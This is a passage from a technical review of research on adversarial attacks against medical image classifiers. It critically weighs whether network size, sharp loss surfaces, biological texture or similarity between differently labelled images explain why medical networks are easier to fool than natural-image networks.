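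With a limit on the change to each pixel, the perturbation changed 83% to 90% of predictions for skin lesions and 72% to 75% for OCT scans, depending on the network. For chest X-rays, five architectures had fooling rates of 71% to 80%, while the two versions of VGG had rates of about 50%. VGG's lower rate isn't good evidence of robustness. The perturbation made both versions call nearly every X-ray normal, which left them with almost no diagnostic value. Their fooling rates were only about 50% because half of the test X-rays were normal to begin with.

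Rodriguez and colleagues discount these results because Hirano and colleagues tested only advanced ImageNet designs, all of which they consider too large for medicine. By parameter count, not all of them are large. DenseNet-121, one of the seven, has about 7 million parameters without its original final layer, fewer than CBR-LargeT, while Inception-ResNet-v2 has about 54 million. The larger network had a modestly higher fooling rate on all three tasks: 90% against 83% for skin lesions, 74% against 73% for OCT and 77% against 72% for chest X-rays. These differences are much smaller than the one between CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50, even though Inception-ResNet-v2 is about eight times the size of DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 is very deep, however, so depth could still matter more than parameter count.

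The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because their attacks measure different things. Hirano and colleagues allowed changes of about 10 brightness levels for skin lesions and chest X-rays and about 15 for OCT. A universal perturbation has to be that large because it must work on many images. It reveals directions in which a whole class is weak, whereas the overparameterization argument is about how close the decision boundary is to each image. Two networks could have similar fooling rates under a universal perturbation of 10 levels but very different rates under one-level attacks tailored to each image.

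### What size does to networks for everyday images

Studies of non-medical images disagree on whether larger networks are more robust after standard training. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks better resisted one-step attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, especially when the perturbations were small. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* found that this kind of advantage disappeared under a stronger attack.

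Kurakin and colleagues scaled the size of an ImageNet network by factors from 0.5 to 2 and trained each size with and without adversarial training. Without it, an intermediate size was the most robust. They suggest that a network gains robustness as it grows until it is large enough to overfit. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks kept rising with size, and robustness to iterative attacks mostly did too.

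An optimum of this kind could reconcile many of the findings. A ResNet-50 might be too large for a few thousand chest X-rays but about right for ImageNet. No study has located the optimum for a medical task, though, and it would probably change with the architecture. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Attacks affected a 1.5-megabyte network and a 512.6-megabyte network to a similar degree. The paper concludes that parameter counts are not a sound basis for comparing networks with different structures. The same objection applies to comparing CBR-LargeT with a ResNet.

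### Why an effect of size would not explain the gap

Suppose that the whole advantage of CBR-LargeT did come from its size. This would be useful to know when choosing a medical network, but it wouldn't explain why medical networks are more fragile than networks for everyday photographs. ResNet-50 is the same size whichever images it classifies. For size to explain the difference, reducing it would have to help more on medical images than on natural ones. Let r be a network's median minimal perturbation on a given kind of image. The condition is then

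$$\frac{r_{\text{medical}}(\text{small network})}{r_{\text{medical}}(\text{ResNet-50})} \;>\; \frac{r_{\text{natural}}(\text{small network})}{r_{\text{natural}}(\text{ResNet-50})}$$

If a smaller network doubled r on both kinds of image, both would become harder to attack, but the ratio between their r values would stay the same.

Rodriguez and colleagues' 2022 study tested only medical images. Rodriguez's dissertation adds some evidence on non-medical images by repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, with a plain six-layer network in place of CBR-LargeT. Rodriguez also made two-class and four-class versions of both datasets to match the medical tasks. Smaller networks were more robust on all three versions of CIFAR-10, particularly under PGD, although the smallest were slightly less accurate on clean images. On handwritten digits, size made little difference with two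 or ten classes, but the smaller network did better with four.

Small networks therefore also have an advantage on at least one set of everyday photographs. This contradicts the 2022 paper's premise that larger networks are generally more robust on natural images. It also weakens the case that size is a specifically medical problem, though the inequality could still hold if the advantage is larger in medicine. Testing this would require measuring minimal perturbations for the same small and large networks on both kinds of image, with all images the same size, since Rodriguez's CIFAR-10 images were smaller than the medical ones.

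Ma and colleagues could reply that the fragility comes from using a large network for a simple task, and that a two-class version of CIFAR-10 is simple too. Any easy task would then produce the fragility, so it would have no special connection with medicine. The available evidence on easy tasks is mostly against this explanation. If it were right, adding classes should make a network less vulnerable, but it tends to make it more vulnerable. However, the number of classes is only one part of what makes a task hard.

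Network size also can't explain the differences between medical tasks in Rodriguez and colleagues' own table. Under PGD, ResNet-50 was 44% accurate on dermoscopy images with a perturbation limit of a tenth of a brightness level, and 36% accurate on OCT scans with a limit of two levels, which is 20 times as large. The OCT dataset had nearly five times as many images, and its four classes made the attack somewhat harder because it targeted the least likely class. But the network was the same for both tasks apart from its final layer, so it would be equally oversized for both if size meant only the number of parameters.

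## Do sharp loss surfaces and biological textures explain the fragility?

Ma and colleagues argued that an oversized network makes the loss surface sharp, and supported this largely with plots of how the loss rises around individual images. They also proposed that the complex textures of living tissue in the images contribute to the fragility, and supported this with a second set of pictures.

### Drawing the loss around an image

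An input loss surface describes how a network's loss changes when the image changes and the network stays fixed. An image has so many pixel values that a plot can show only a thin slice of the surface. Ma and colleagues used a slice with two directions:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon_1\, g + \varepsilon_2\, g^{\perp}$$

The first direction, g, is the sign of the gradient of the network under test, which is the direction FGSM uses. The second, g⊥, comes from the gradients of surrogate models, which are separately trained networks. The plot shows the loss as the height of a surface as ε₁ and ε₂ increase from 0 to 8/255. The edge where ε₂ is zero therefore shows the loss on exactly the images that FGSM would produce. At the corner where ε₁ and ε₂ are both 8/255, a pixel changes by 16 brightness levels if the two directions have the same sign and does not change if their signs are opposite.

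They describe the loss surfaces around medical images as extremely sharp and those around natural images as flat. The figure consists of nine picture files, so it probably covers only a few images. In the text, they neither explain how they chose the images nor give a numerical measure of sharpness.

Wasserman calls the sharper loss surfaces key to the conclusion that medical networks are more vulnerable. This view has some merit, because Ma and colleagues put medical images and everyday photographs through the same procedure only in their plots. But a few plots are limited evidence for that conclusion.

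The loss surfaces around photographs are also probably not as flat as they look. If a network misclassifies an image, the correct class has at most half of the probability, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Benz and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 was 10.6% accurate under FGSM at 1/255. The loss was therefore at least 0.69 for about nine in ten photographs after a change of one brightness level, which is an eighth of the way along the plot. The surfaces may look flat only because the loss around medical images rises so much higher.

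### Cause or restatement?

A loss that rises steeply under small changes to the image is close to what fragility means. In a two-class task, the decision boundary is exactly where the loss equals 0.69, so if the loss reaches 0.69 after a tiny change, the minimal perturbation is tiny by definition. Explaining the fragility also requires explaining why the surface is steep. Ma and colleagues attribute the steepness to network size, but they did not test that part of their account.

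The phrase "loss landscape" causes some confusion because researchers use it both for the loss as a function of the input image and for the loss as a function of the network's weights. The second surface shows how the loss changes when training or rounding alters the weights while the images stay the same. The two surfaces can differ a great deal. For a single unit with score w · x, the gradient of the score is w with respect to the image and x with respect to the weights, so large weights make the first surface steep and bright images make the second steep. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* blurs this distinction when it reports Ma and colleagues' finding as "suboptimal loss landscapes", which sounds like a failure to find good weights.

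The height of the input surface beyond 0.69 is a separate matter. It depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answer, which has little to do with how easily an attacker can produce one. A two-class example makes this precise. Let m(x) be the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, so that the network is right when m is positive. The loss is

$$L(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{-c\,m(x)}\big)$$

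where c is a positive number that scales the scores. Multiplying the weights and biases of the final layer by 10 raises c from 1 to 10. The sign of c·m(x) is always the sign of m(x), so every image keeps its label, the decision boundary stays where it was, and every minimal perturbation is unchanged.

Suppose that network A starts with a margin of 1 on some image, and that an attack lowers the margin by 2 for each brightness level. Network B starts with the same margin but loses 4 per level, which makes it twice as fragile. These are the losses:

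| Network | Minimal perturbation | Clean image | 0.25 levels | 0.5 levels | 1 level | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, c = 1 | 0.5 levels | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 15 |
| A, c = 10 | 0.5 levels | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.69 | 10 | 150 |
| B, c = 1 | 0.25 levels | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 3.05 | 31 |

Network B fails first, even though the confident version of network A looks by far the sharpest on a plot that runs to eight levels. Its peak is nearly five times as high as B's.

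Even the word "sharp" depends on where one looks. At the clean image itself, the loss of network A rises at a rate of 0.54 per level when c is 1 but only 0.0009 when c is 10. The confident version is flatter near the image and steeper further out. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so in principle they choose the same perturbation for both. (In practice, a very large c can make the gradient vanish, as described earlier for extremely confident networks.)

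A fairer plot would remove the effect of c. The earlier estimate of the budget needed to reach the boundary, m(x)/‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁, does this because c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

### Long training and few classes

Ordinary training tends to raise c. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, larger scores push the loss on them closer to zero without moving the boundary. Ma and colleagues trained each network for 300 passes through the data, according to the revised version of their study. After that many passes, even with small random rotations and shifts of the images, the chest X-ray network could well have become extremely confident.

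This effect is limited because a larger c also raises the loss on every misclassified training image. If the network keeps making mistakes, raising c eventually stops lowering the total training loss. Ma and colleagues also began with a low learning rate of 0.0001, so their networks may have needed many passes through the training data to learn the task. They don't report the loss or the confidence on clean images, either of which would help show how much of the sharpness comes from scaling.

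The number of classes also affects the plots. In a two-class task, the boundary always lies at a loss of 0.69. With 1,000 classes, an image can reach the boundary at any loss from 0.69 to 6.9, depending on how the network divides the probability among the wrong classes. A reader can therefore use the height of the surface to find the boundary in a two-class medical plot, but not in an ImageNet plot.

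The slopes may differ as well. For a classifier with many classes, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

where p_j is the probability of wrong class j, z_j is its score and z_y is the score of the correct class. If several wrong classes are plausible, their gradients point in somewhat different directions and partly cancel. With two classes, there is only one term and nothing to cancel. A two-class surface could therefore be steeper even though, in the experiments described earlier, adding classes generally made networks easier to fool.

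Scaling may not be the only reason the medical surfaces were sharp. At 0.3/255, the chest X-ray network was more fragile than ordinary ImageNet networks, and some of that difference probably appears in the plots. But the attacks had already established the difference, and the plots do not separate steepness due to fragility from steepness due to confidence.

### What similar plots mean elsewhere

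In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) applied the same formula to an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. They found that the loss surface was highly curved near the image and took this as evidence of gradient masking, in which the local gradient misleads an attacker about where the loss is high.

At a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack fooled a standard Inception v3 on 69.6% of images but the specially trained version on only 26.6%. Perturbations calculated on another network fooled the specially trained version on 36.3%, although transferred perturbations are usually weaker. The specially trained network had a larger average gradient, 0.17 compared with 0.10. Its loss surface was therefore steeper at the image, and it was also more curved nearby. The network still resisted the one-step attack better, partly because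 the curvature misdirected the attack.

Later researchers have used such plots mainly to check whether they can trust an attack. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found a convoluted surface after training on FGSM and a smooth one after training on PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the spiky surface of a defence that had appeared effective because gradient attacks got stuck in the surface's many dips. A rough surface can therefore make a network look more robust than it is, which is the opposite of the effect that Ma and colleagues describe.

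Better evidence links robustness to curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss surface changes. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, and argues that directly reducing curvature makes a network more robust. If medical networks had unusually curved loss surfaces, that could explain their fragility.

The paper also suggests a rough test for curvature. PGD should do much better than FGSM on a curved surface, because PGD recalculates the slope as it goes. At 0.3/255, the chest X-ray network's accuracy was 16.3% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD, a gap of about 16 points. For Benz and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50, the gap was 23 points. At 1/255, the gap was 30 points for dermoscopy, 10 for ImageNet and 1 for fundus photographs. Some of these gaps are limited by accuracies close to zero, and the two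 studies used different PGD settings, but there is no consistent sign that medical surfaces are more curved.

### The texture argument

Ma and colleagues' other explanation is biological texture. They compared saliency maps of medical images and photographs, and found that in some medical images the network was sensitive to a much larger region than in the ImageNet examples. They suggest that rich biological textures cause the network to respond to areas that may be unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more pixels to exploit. They concede that this is only a partial explanation, since some natural images also have complex textures.

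The size of the sensitive region does matter to an attacker, but the strength of the gradient matters just as much. If the surface is roughly straight over the budget ε, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, as with the linear classifier described earlier. If a tenth of the pixels in one map have a gradient of 10, half of the pixels in another have a gradient of 1, and the rest in both have zero, the second map's sensitive region is five times as large, yet the same attack raises the loss twice as much on the first. This difference is hidden when each map is shaded relative to its own strongest pixel, as is common.

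Saliency maps also don't show why a network responds to a region. A wide map could reflect distracting textures, a poorly trained network, or a disease with widespread signs. Diabetic retinopathy can cause small lesions across much of the retina, so a good classifier should be sensitive to a large area. Ma and colleagues did not measure texture in any of their images or compare photographs with complex textures to those with simple ones.

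Some later papers have changed the argument about textures into one about high frequencies, meaning fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next. The questionnaire paper attributes this idea to Ma and colleagues, who wrote only about complex textures. Because small perturbations defeat cancer-imaging models, Borra and colleagues infer that these models rely heavily on high-frequency patterns. That reasoning would apply equally to ImageNet networks, which also fail under perturbations of one brightness level.

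Research on image frequency offers a plausible mechanism. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, describes work suggesting that people recognize images mostly from their coarse structure, while networks also use fine, high-frequency detail that people can't see and that an attacker can therefore change unnoticed. The survey also reports that adversarial training makes networks harder to fool with high-frequency changes but more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. This mechanism applies to image classifiers in general. Explaining a medical gap would require evidence that medical networks depend on fine detail more than comparable natural-image networks do.

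The most direct test would blur or filter medical images and photographs by the same amount, retrain the networks, and again measure the smallest perturbations that change their predictions. Several existing experiments offer partial evidence. Dong and colleagues describe work by Taghanaki and others on medical networks with max-pooling layers, which shrink an internal map by keeping the largest value in each small block. Replacing these with layers that take the average made several architectures much more robust. Averaging dampens patterns that flip from pixel to pixel, so the result fits the idea that fine detail matters, although Dong and colleagues attribute it to the new layers covering a wider area of the image. The experiment had no natural-image control, so it can't show that the problem is worse in medicine.

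Other results suggest that texture is not the main cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs by copying pixels, which added no texture, but networks trained on the larger images were easier to fool. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on one collection of skin images, divided into either two or three classes. The texture was the same in both cases, but the three-class networks were much easier to fool. They attacked the networks at 1/255 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 36.9% with two classes and from 60.0% to 8.5% with three. However, the networks had low accuracy even before the attack, and the two tasks may rely on different parts of an image.

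### Are medical images too alike?

A rival explanation is that medical images resemble one another. Clinics take X-rays in standard positions, and healthy chests look much alike. Hasan and colleagues cite this standardization and the overlap between foreground and background as reasons for greater fragility. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) make a related argument about OCT scans in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* Most of each scan is nearly the same whatever the diagnosis, which makes it hard for a network to learn to tell diseases apart.

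The standardization explanation is compatible with the texture argument, since images can be intricate and still look alike, but their predictions differ. Smoothing the images should reduce the fragility if texture causes it. If standardization is the cause, everyday photographs should become easier to attack when they are equally uniform, such as faces photographed from the same angle in the same light.

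The similarity between medical images could also help a network. Dong and colleagues note that these images share a biological structure and suggest using it to build better defences. They also found that a chest X-ray network trained on attacks of up to 4/255 had a higher AUC on clean images than a standard one (73.6% against 71.0%). They attribute the gain to the images' similar backgrounds, reasoning that slightly perturbed copies make useful extra training images when the originals are so alike. They did not test this explanation separately.

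Ma and colleagues tested three tasks, and their results don't fit the standardization hypothesis. They describe their fundus photographs as coming from a variety of imaging conditions, yet FGSM at 1/255 reduced accuracy on them to 1.2%, compared with 1.9% on chest X-rays and 30% on dermoscopy images. Differences in training data and disease could explain this ordering, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the hypothesis.

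Standardization alone does not explain fragility, because a classifier can ignore a background that never changes. Suppose that every scan has an identical background and that a disease darkens one fixed patch by 20 brightness levels. A classifier can average the patch and place its threshold halfway between healthy and diseased. An attacker who changes each pixel by less than 10 levels cannot move the average past the threshold, however small the patch is.

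Real lesions vary in position and shape, and some are barely darker than the tissue around them. If similarity makes medical classifiers fragile, the relevant similarity is between images with different diagnoses, which Konz and Mazurowski set out to measure.

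## Are differently labelled medical images too similar to each other?

A small tumour can change the label of a breast MRI slice from healthy to cancerous while most of the image stays the same, whereas everyday photographs with different labels usually look very different. Konz and Mazurowski argue that this makes medical networks more fragile, because they have to change their answer when the image changes only slightly. They matched more conditions than the earlier comparisons and still found that medical networks were usually easier to attack.

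They use "medical" to mean radiology, such as X-rays, CT and MRI. Two of Ma and colleagues' three tasks, classifying fundus photographs and skin lesions, fall outside that definition.

### Measuring similarity

Konz and Mazurowski introduce a measure called label sharpness. For a dataset with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, it is

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert_2}$$

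where x_j and x_k are two images and y_j and y_k are their labels. The denominator is the Euclidean distance between the images, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. The numerator is 1 for images with different labels and 0 otherwise, so label sharpness is one divided by the distance between the closest two images with different labels.

They estimate label sharpness from 1,000 images, half from each class. For natural datasets, which have more than two classes, they average the estimate over 25 random pairs of classes. Label sharpness is typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the natural ones. The closest images with different labels are therefore about 4,000 units apart in a typical medical dataset and 10,000 in a natural one.

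Label sharpness depends on one pair of images, so it is sensitive to labelling errors. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that SVHN, a natural dataset of photographed house numbers, contains the same image twice with different labels. The distance between the two copies is zero, so label sharpness would be infinite for any sample that included both, though a sample of 1,000 images usually won't.

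Data preparation also affects label sharpness. Konz and Mazurowski label a breast MRI slice positive if it contains part of a tumour, and negative only if it lies at least five slices away from any positive one. With a smaller gap, very similar slices of the same breast would have opposite labels, and label sharpness would probably rise. Their prostate slices all take the risk score of the whole scan, so a slice labelled high-risk may show no cancer. Some of the similarity between classes may therefore come from how researchers slice and label scans rather than from the disease.

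### Eleven datasets under the same attack

The seven medical tasks were:

- detecting gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, on MRI
- detecting breast cancer on MRI
- scoring prostate cancer risk on MRI
- detecting bleeding in the brain on CT
- detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays
- detecting abnormalities on X-rays of bones and joints
- detecting osteoarthritis on knee X-rays

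The natural datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Konz and Mazurowski turned each into a two-class task by picking two classes at random, and averaged the results over five such pairs. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, trained on 500 to 1,750 images with equal numbers from each class, and tested on 750. They used ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and VGG networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers.

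This design removes several problems with the comparisons described earlier, because the number of classes, image size, number of training images, architecture and attack are the same on both sides.

The attack was FGSM, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. In one set of examples, FGSM at 2/255 reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained on 1,750 medical images to below 3% on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.7%, almost exactly what the network would score by giving every image the same answer.

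Konz and Mazurowski measured fragility mainly by the average increase in loss under attack. The table shows the correlation between this increase and label sharpness, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means networks trained on datasets with higher label sharpness tended to be more fragile.

| Datasets | Budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
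| All eleven | 1/255 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| All eleven | 8/255 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Seven medical | 1/255 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Seven medical | 8/255 | 0.31 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Four natural | 1/255 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Four natural | 8/255 | −0.58 | −0.47 | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.66 |

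Every correlation computed across all eleven datasets is positive, but this could happen even if label sharpness had no effect on fragility. Medical datasets have higher label sharpness, and medical networks might be more fragile for an unrelated reason, such as being worse at their tasks. Label sharpness and fragility would then still rise together when we pool medical and non-medical datasets.

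The correlations within each group are a better test because they leave out the overall difference between medical and natural images, and they support the hypothesis much less. Among the natural datasets, the correlation is negative for every network at every budget, the opposite of the prediction. Among the medical datasets, it is moderately positive for the VGG networks but close to zero or negative for two of the three ResNets at 8/255.

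These correlations come from very few datasets. If each dataset counts once, a correlation across seven must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the medical correlations does. With four datasets it must reach 0.95, so the negative results could be due to chance or to one unusual dataset. MNIST is a likely candidate, since Joel and colleagues found that networks trained on it withstood far larger perturbations than networks trained on CIFAR-10.

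### What the design left unmatched

The medical networks were worse at their tasks even before the attack. With 1,000 training images, the six pleural effusion networks had losses of 0.67 to 1.35 on clean test images, and the CIFAR-10 networks had losses of 0.40 to 0.98. Four of the pleural effusion networks had losses above 0.69, which is the loss from answering "50% likely" for every image in a two-class task. When Konz and Mazurowski increased the training sets to 9,250 images, the CIFAR-10 losses fell to between 0.08 and 0.18, but the pleural effusion losses fell only to between 0.60 and 0.77.

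This difference is a serious alternative explanation, as it was for Joel and colleagues' CT and mammogram networks. It is also hard to separate from label sharpness, because the study's main result is that networks trained on datasets with higher label sharpness tend to have a higher loss on clean images. Similar classes might therefore make networks fragile indirectly, by making the task hard to learn. A fair test would compare medical and natural tasks on which the networks are equally accurate.

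The increase in loss is also an imperfect measure of fragility because, like the height of Ma and colleagues' loss surfaces, it partly reflects confidence. For all six networks, the correlation across the eleven datasets is weaker at 8/255 than at 1/255, as we would expect if confidence matters more at larger perturbations, once most images have crossed the decision boundary. Training settings could also affect confidence. The VGG networks needed a learning rate 100 times lower on SVHN than on the other datasets, which may have left them less confident.

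Konz and Mazurowski used the loss because the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction is very hard to compute exactly. But they could have put an upper bound on it by running PGD at a series of small perturbation sizes, and they used no attack stronger than FGSM. Their appendix also plots the fall in accuracy, which doesn't depend on confidence in the same way, but all the correlations in their tables are for the loss.

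Three of the natural datasets, which show digits, house numbers and very small objects, consist of images about 30 pixels wide that Konz and Mazurowski enlarged to 224. Enlargement adds no detail, so these images have as many pixels as the medical ones but less real detail. The most informative comparison is between ImageNet and the seven medical datasets, because ImageNet is the only control with real detail at that size. However, that comparison includes only one natural dataset, and the tables combine ImageNet with the enlarged datasets, so the evidence for a gap depends partly on the enlarged images.

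The medical tasks may not need much fine detail either. Konz and Mazurowski trained a ResNet-18 on the medical images at sizes from 32 to 512 pixels, and accuracy was only slightly lower at the smallest sizes.

### Greyscale and colour

A mismatch in colour channels also affects label sharpness itself. Radiology images are greyscale, with one value per pixel, while colour photographs have three. In the instructions for their code (*intrinsic-properties*), Konz and Mazurowski advise users to compare datasets with the same number of channels, but the main results in their paper keep each dataset's original number.

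This matters because distance depends on the number of values in each image. Copying each grey value into three channels triples the sum of squared differences, which multiplies every distance by √3 (about 1.73). Label sharpness falls by the same factor, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The medical figure would then be about 1.4 times that of a colour dataset at 1 × 10⁻⁴, instead of 2.5 times.

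Konz and Mazurowski repeated the measurement with every image in three channels. They say such changes multiply the label sharpness of all datasets by the same constant, but that can't be exactly right, because converting greyscale images to colour doesn't change the datasets already in colour. The medical datasets may still have the highest label sharpness after the conversion, but the difference is probably smaller than in the paper's main results.

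### From similar images to a fragile network

Konz and Mazurowski also give a theoretical reason to expect a link. They state that, with enough training images, the lower bound on a network's average minimal perturbation is inversely proportional to the label sharpness.

The proof starts from a result by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let M be the correct class's lead over the next-highest score, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its scores can change as the image changes. A perturbation δ cannot change the network's answer if

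$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If the scores change slowly, an attacker has to move the image a long way to close the lead. Konz and Mazurowski then argue that L approaches K as the training set grows, because the network learns to match the labels more closely. Replacing L with K gives the 1/K rule. (The result limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation, while they limit the change to each pixel. For images of a fixed size, this affects only the constant.)

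Any perturbation smaller than the lower bound is certain to fail. If label sharpness doubles, this guaranteed safe distance halves, but the distance at which an attack succeeds could stay the same. When Tsuzuku and colleagues attacked a network with standard training, the smallest successful perturbation they found was roughly 80 times the guaranteed safe distance. Most of that gap arose because L is hard to calculate, so they had to use a cautious upper limit. With their best estimate of the true L, the gap was about a factor of two.

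A network's own Lipschitz constant, L, may be quite informative about its fragility. The weak step in the proof is replacing L with the label sharpness, K. K depends only on real images, and the argument that L approaches K also compares the network's outputs only on real images. Konz and Mazurowski say in a footnote that these assumptions exclude adversarially perturbed images, but the guarantee needs a limit on how fast the network's scores change between a real image and a perturbed one.

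Suppose, for example, that images have only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. In every real image x₂ is 100, and the label depends on whether x₁ is above 120. One network uses the score x₁ − 120, and another uses x₁ − 120 + 50(x₂ − 100). The networks give the same score to every real image, so they are equally accurate. But raising x₂ by one level raises the second network's score by 50. No real image has a different x₂, so neither the label sharpness nor the network's scores on real images would reveal this weakness.

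The proof also requires a very large training set, because each new image must have a close neighbour in it. The typical distance to that neighbour is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training images and d is the dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. For the chest X-rays, d is at least 15. Increasing N from 500 to 1,750 would therefore shrink the distance by at most about 8%, and halving the distance would take at least 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as many images. The proof therefore probably doesn't apply to the networks in the experiment.

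### How close are the closest images?

Whether the images are too similar for a robust classifier depends on how far an attack can move them, so we first need to know which scale the distances use. Konz and Mazurowski say that they rescaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart, but a label sharpness of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ implies a distance of 4,000. The published figures therefore appear to use the 0 to 255 scale. An example in the code supports this. Two CIFAR-10 classes on the 0 to 1 scale have a label sharpness of 0.106, about a thousand times the paper's typical figure for natural images.

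Changing every value in an image by one level on the 0 to 255 scale moves the image a distance of √n, where n is the number of values. The table compares this distance with the 4,000 units between the closest medical images with different labels.

| | Three channels | One channel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, n | 150,528 | 50,176 |
| Distance moved at a budget of 1/255 | 388 | 224 |
| Budget needed to move 4,000 units | 10.3 levels | 17.9 levels |
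| Budget needed to move halfway, 2,000 units | 5.2 levels | 8.9 levels |

So an attack at 1/255 can cover at most a tenth of the distance between the closest pair. The halfway distance matters because of a theorem by Yang and colleagues. Suppose images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

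For a typical medical dataset, r is about 2,000 units. A classifier of this kind could withstand a budget of five levels on every sampled image, or eight if the images have one channel. Differently labelled images are therefore not similar enough to force a classifier to fail at a budget of 1/255.

The same figures also show that L can be much larger than K, meaning that a network's output can change far more abruptly than the labels require. Suppose that a network is nearly certain of the correct answer but misclassifies the image after a perturbation of 1/255. Its probability for the correct class must have fallen by about 0.5 over no more than 388 units, a rate of at least 0.0013 per unit. That is five times the typical medical label sharpness, or nine times with one channel.

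The theorem assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could occur in each class, but a real classifier has only its training images. An image from a new patient could also be closer to the wrong class than any image in the sample. Konz and Mazurowski found that 1,000 images were enough for a stable estimate of label sharpness, so differently labelled pairs that are much closer together are probably rare in these datasets.

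Euclidean distance can also make two images seem dangerously similar when a small change to each pixel could not erase the difference between them. For example, two greyscale mammograms might be identical except for a calcification of 3 by 3 pixels that is 50 levels brighter than the surrounding tissue. The distance between them is 50 × √9 = 150 units, which gives a label sharpness of 0.0067, about 27 times the typical medical figure. Changing every pixel by one level would move an image farther, by 224 units. But an attacker limited to one level per pixel could not hide the calcification, because it would still be at least 48 levels brighter than the tissue around it. A network might still fail on these images, but not because they are too similar.

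### Separated classes don't guarantee robust networks

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, which suits a per-pixel attack. For each of four datasets, they found the two closest training images with different labels, leaving out a few duplicates and badly corrupted images. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, uses only some of ImageNet's classes. They then attacked networks with ten-step PGD. The table converts their distances and attack budgets to brightness levels.

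| Dataset | Closest pair | Attack budget | Standard training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 levels | 25.5 levels | 99.5% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 levels | 7.9 levels | 93.8% | 0.0% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | 24 levels | 7.9 levels | 95.9% | 2.7% | 54.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 levels | 1.3 levels | 93.5% | 7.9% | 82.3% |

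On Restricted ImageNet, the closest images with different labels are 46 levels apart, so a classifier could in principle withstand perturbations of about 23 levels. The standard network failed on most images at 1.3 levels. Similarity between classes explains little of this weakness, and adversarial training on the same images greatly reduced it.

The distance between classes therefore limits how robust a network can be, and standard training can leave a network far below that limit. The limit may well be lower for medical datasets, because their differently labelled images tend to be more alike. But that would explain the fragility of medical networks only if networks with standard training became more fragile as the limit fell, and the correlations within the medical and natural groups are weak evidence for that.

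Similarity between classes could still increase the amount of training data a robust network needs. *It Is All About Data* describes a theoretical result by Bhattacharjee and others that, for linear classifiers, learning to be robust takes more images than learning to be accurate when the budget is close to the distance between classes. The difference grows with the number of pixel values in an image, but disappears when the classes are much farther apart than the budget. Typical medical classes are at least ten levels apart, so for a linear classifier this effect should be small at a budget of 1/255 but could be substantial at 8/255. Deep networks may behave differently.

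Poor generalization to new images does seem to be a large part of the problem for networks trained to be robust. Yang and colleagues report that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize well. Medical datasets are often small, which could make networks trained on them harder to defend even when the classes are far enough apart.

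### Skin lesions and a better test

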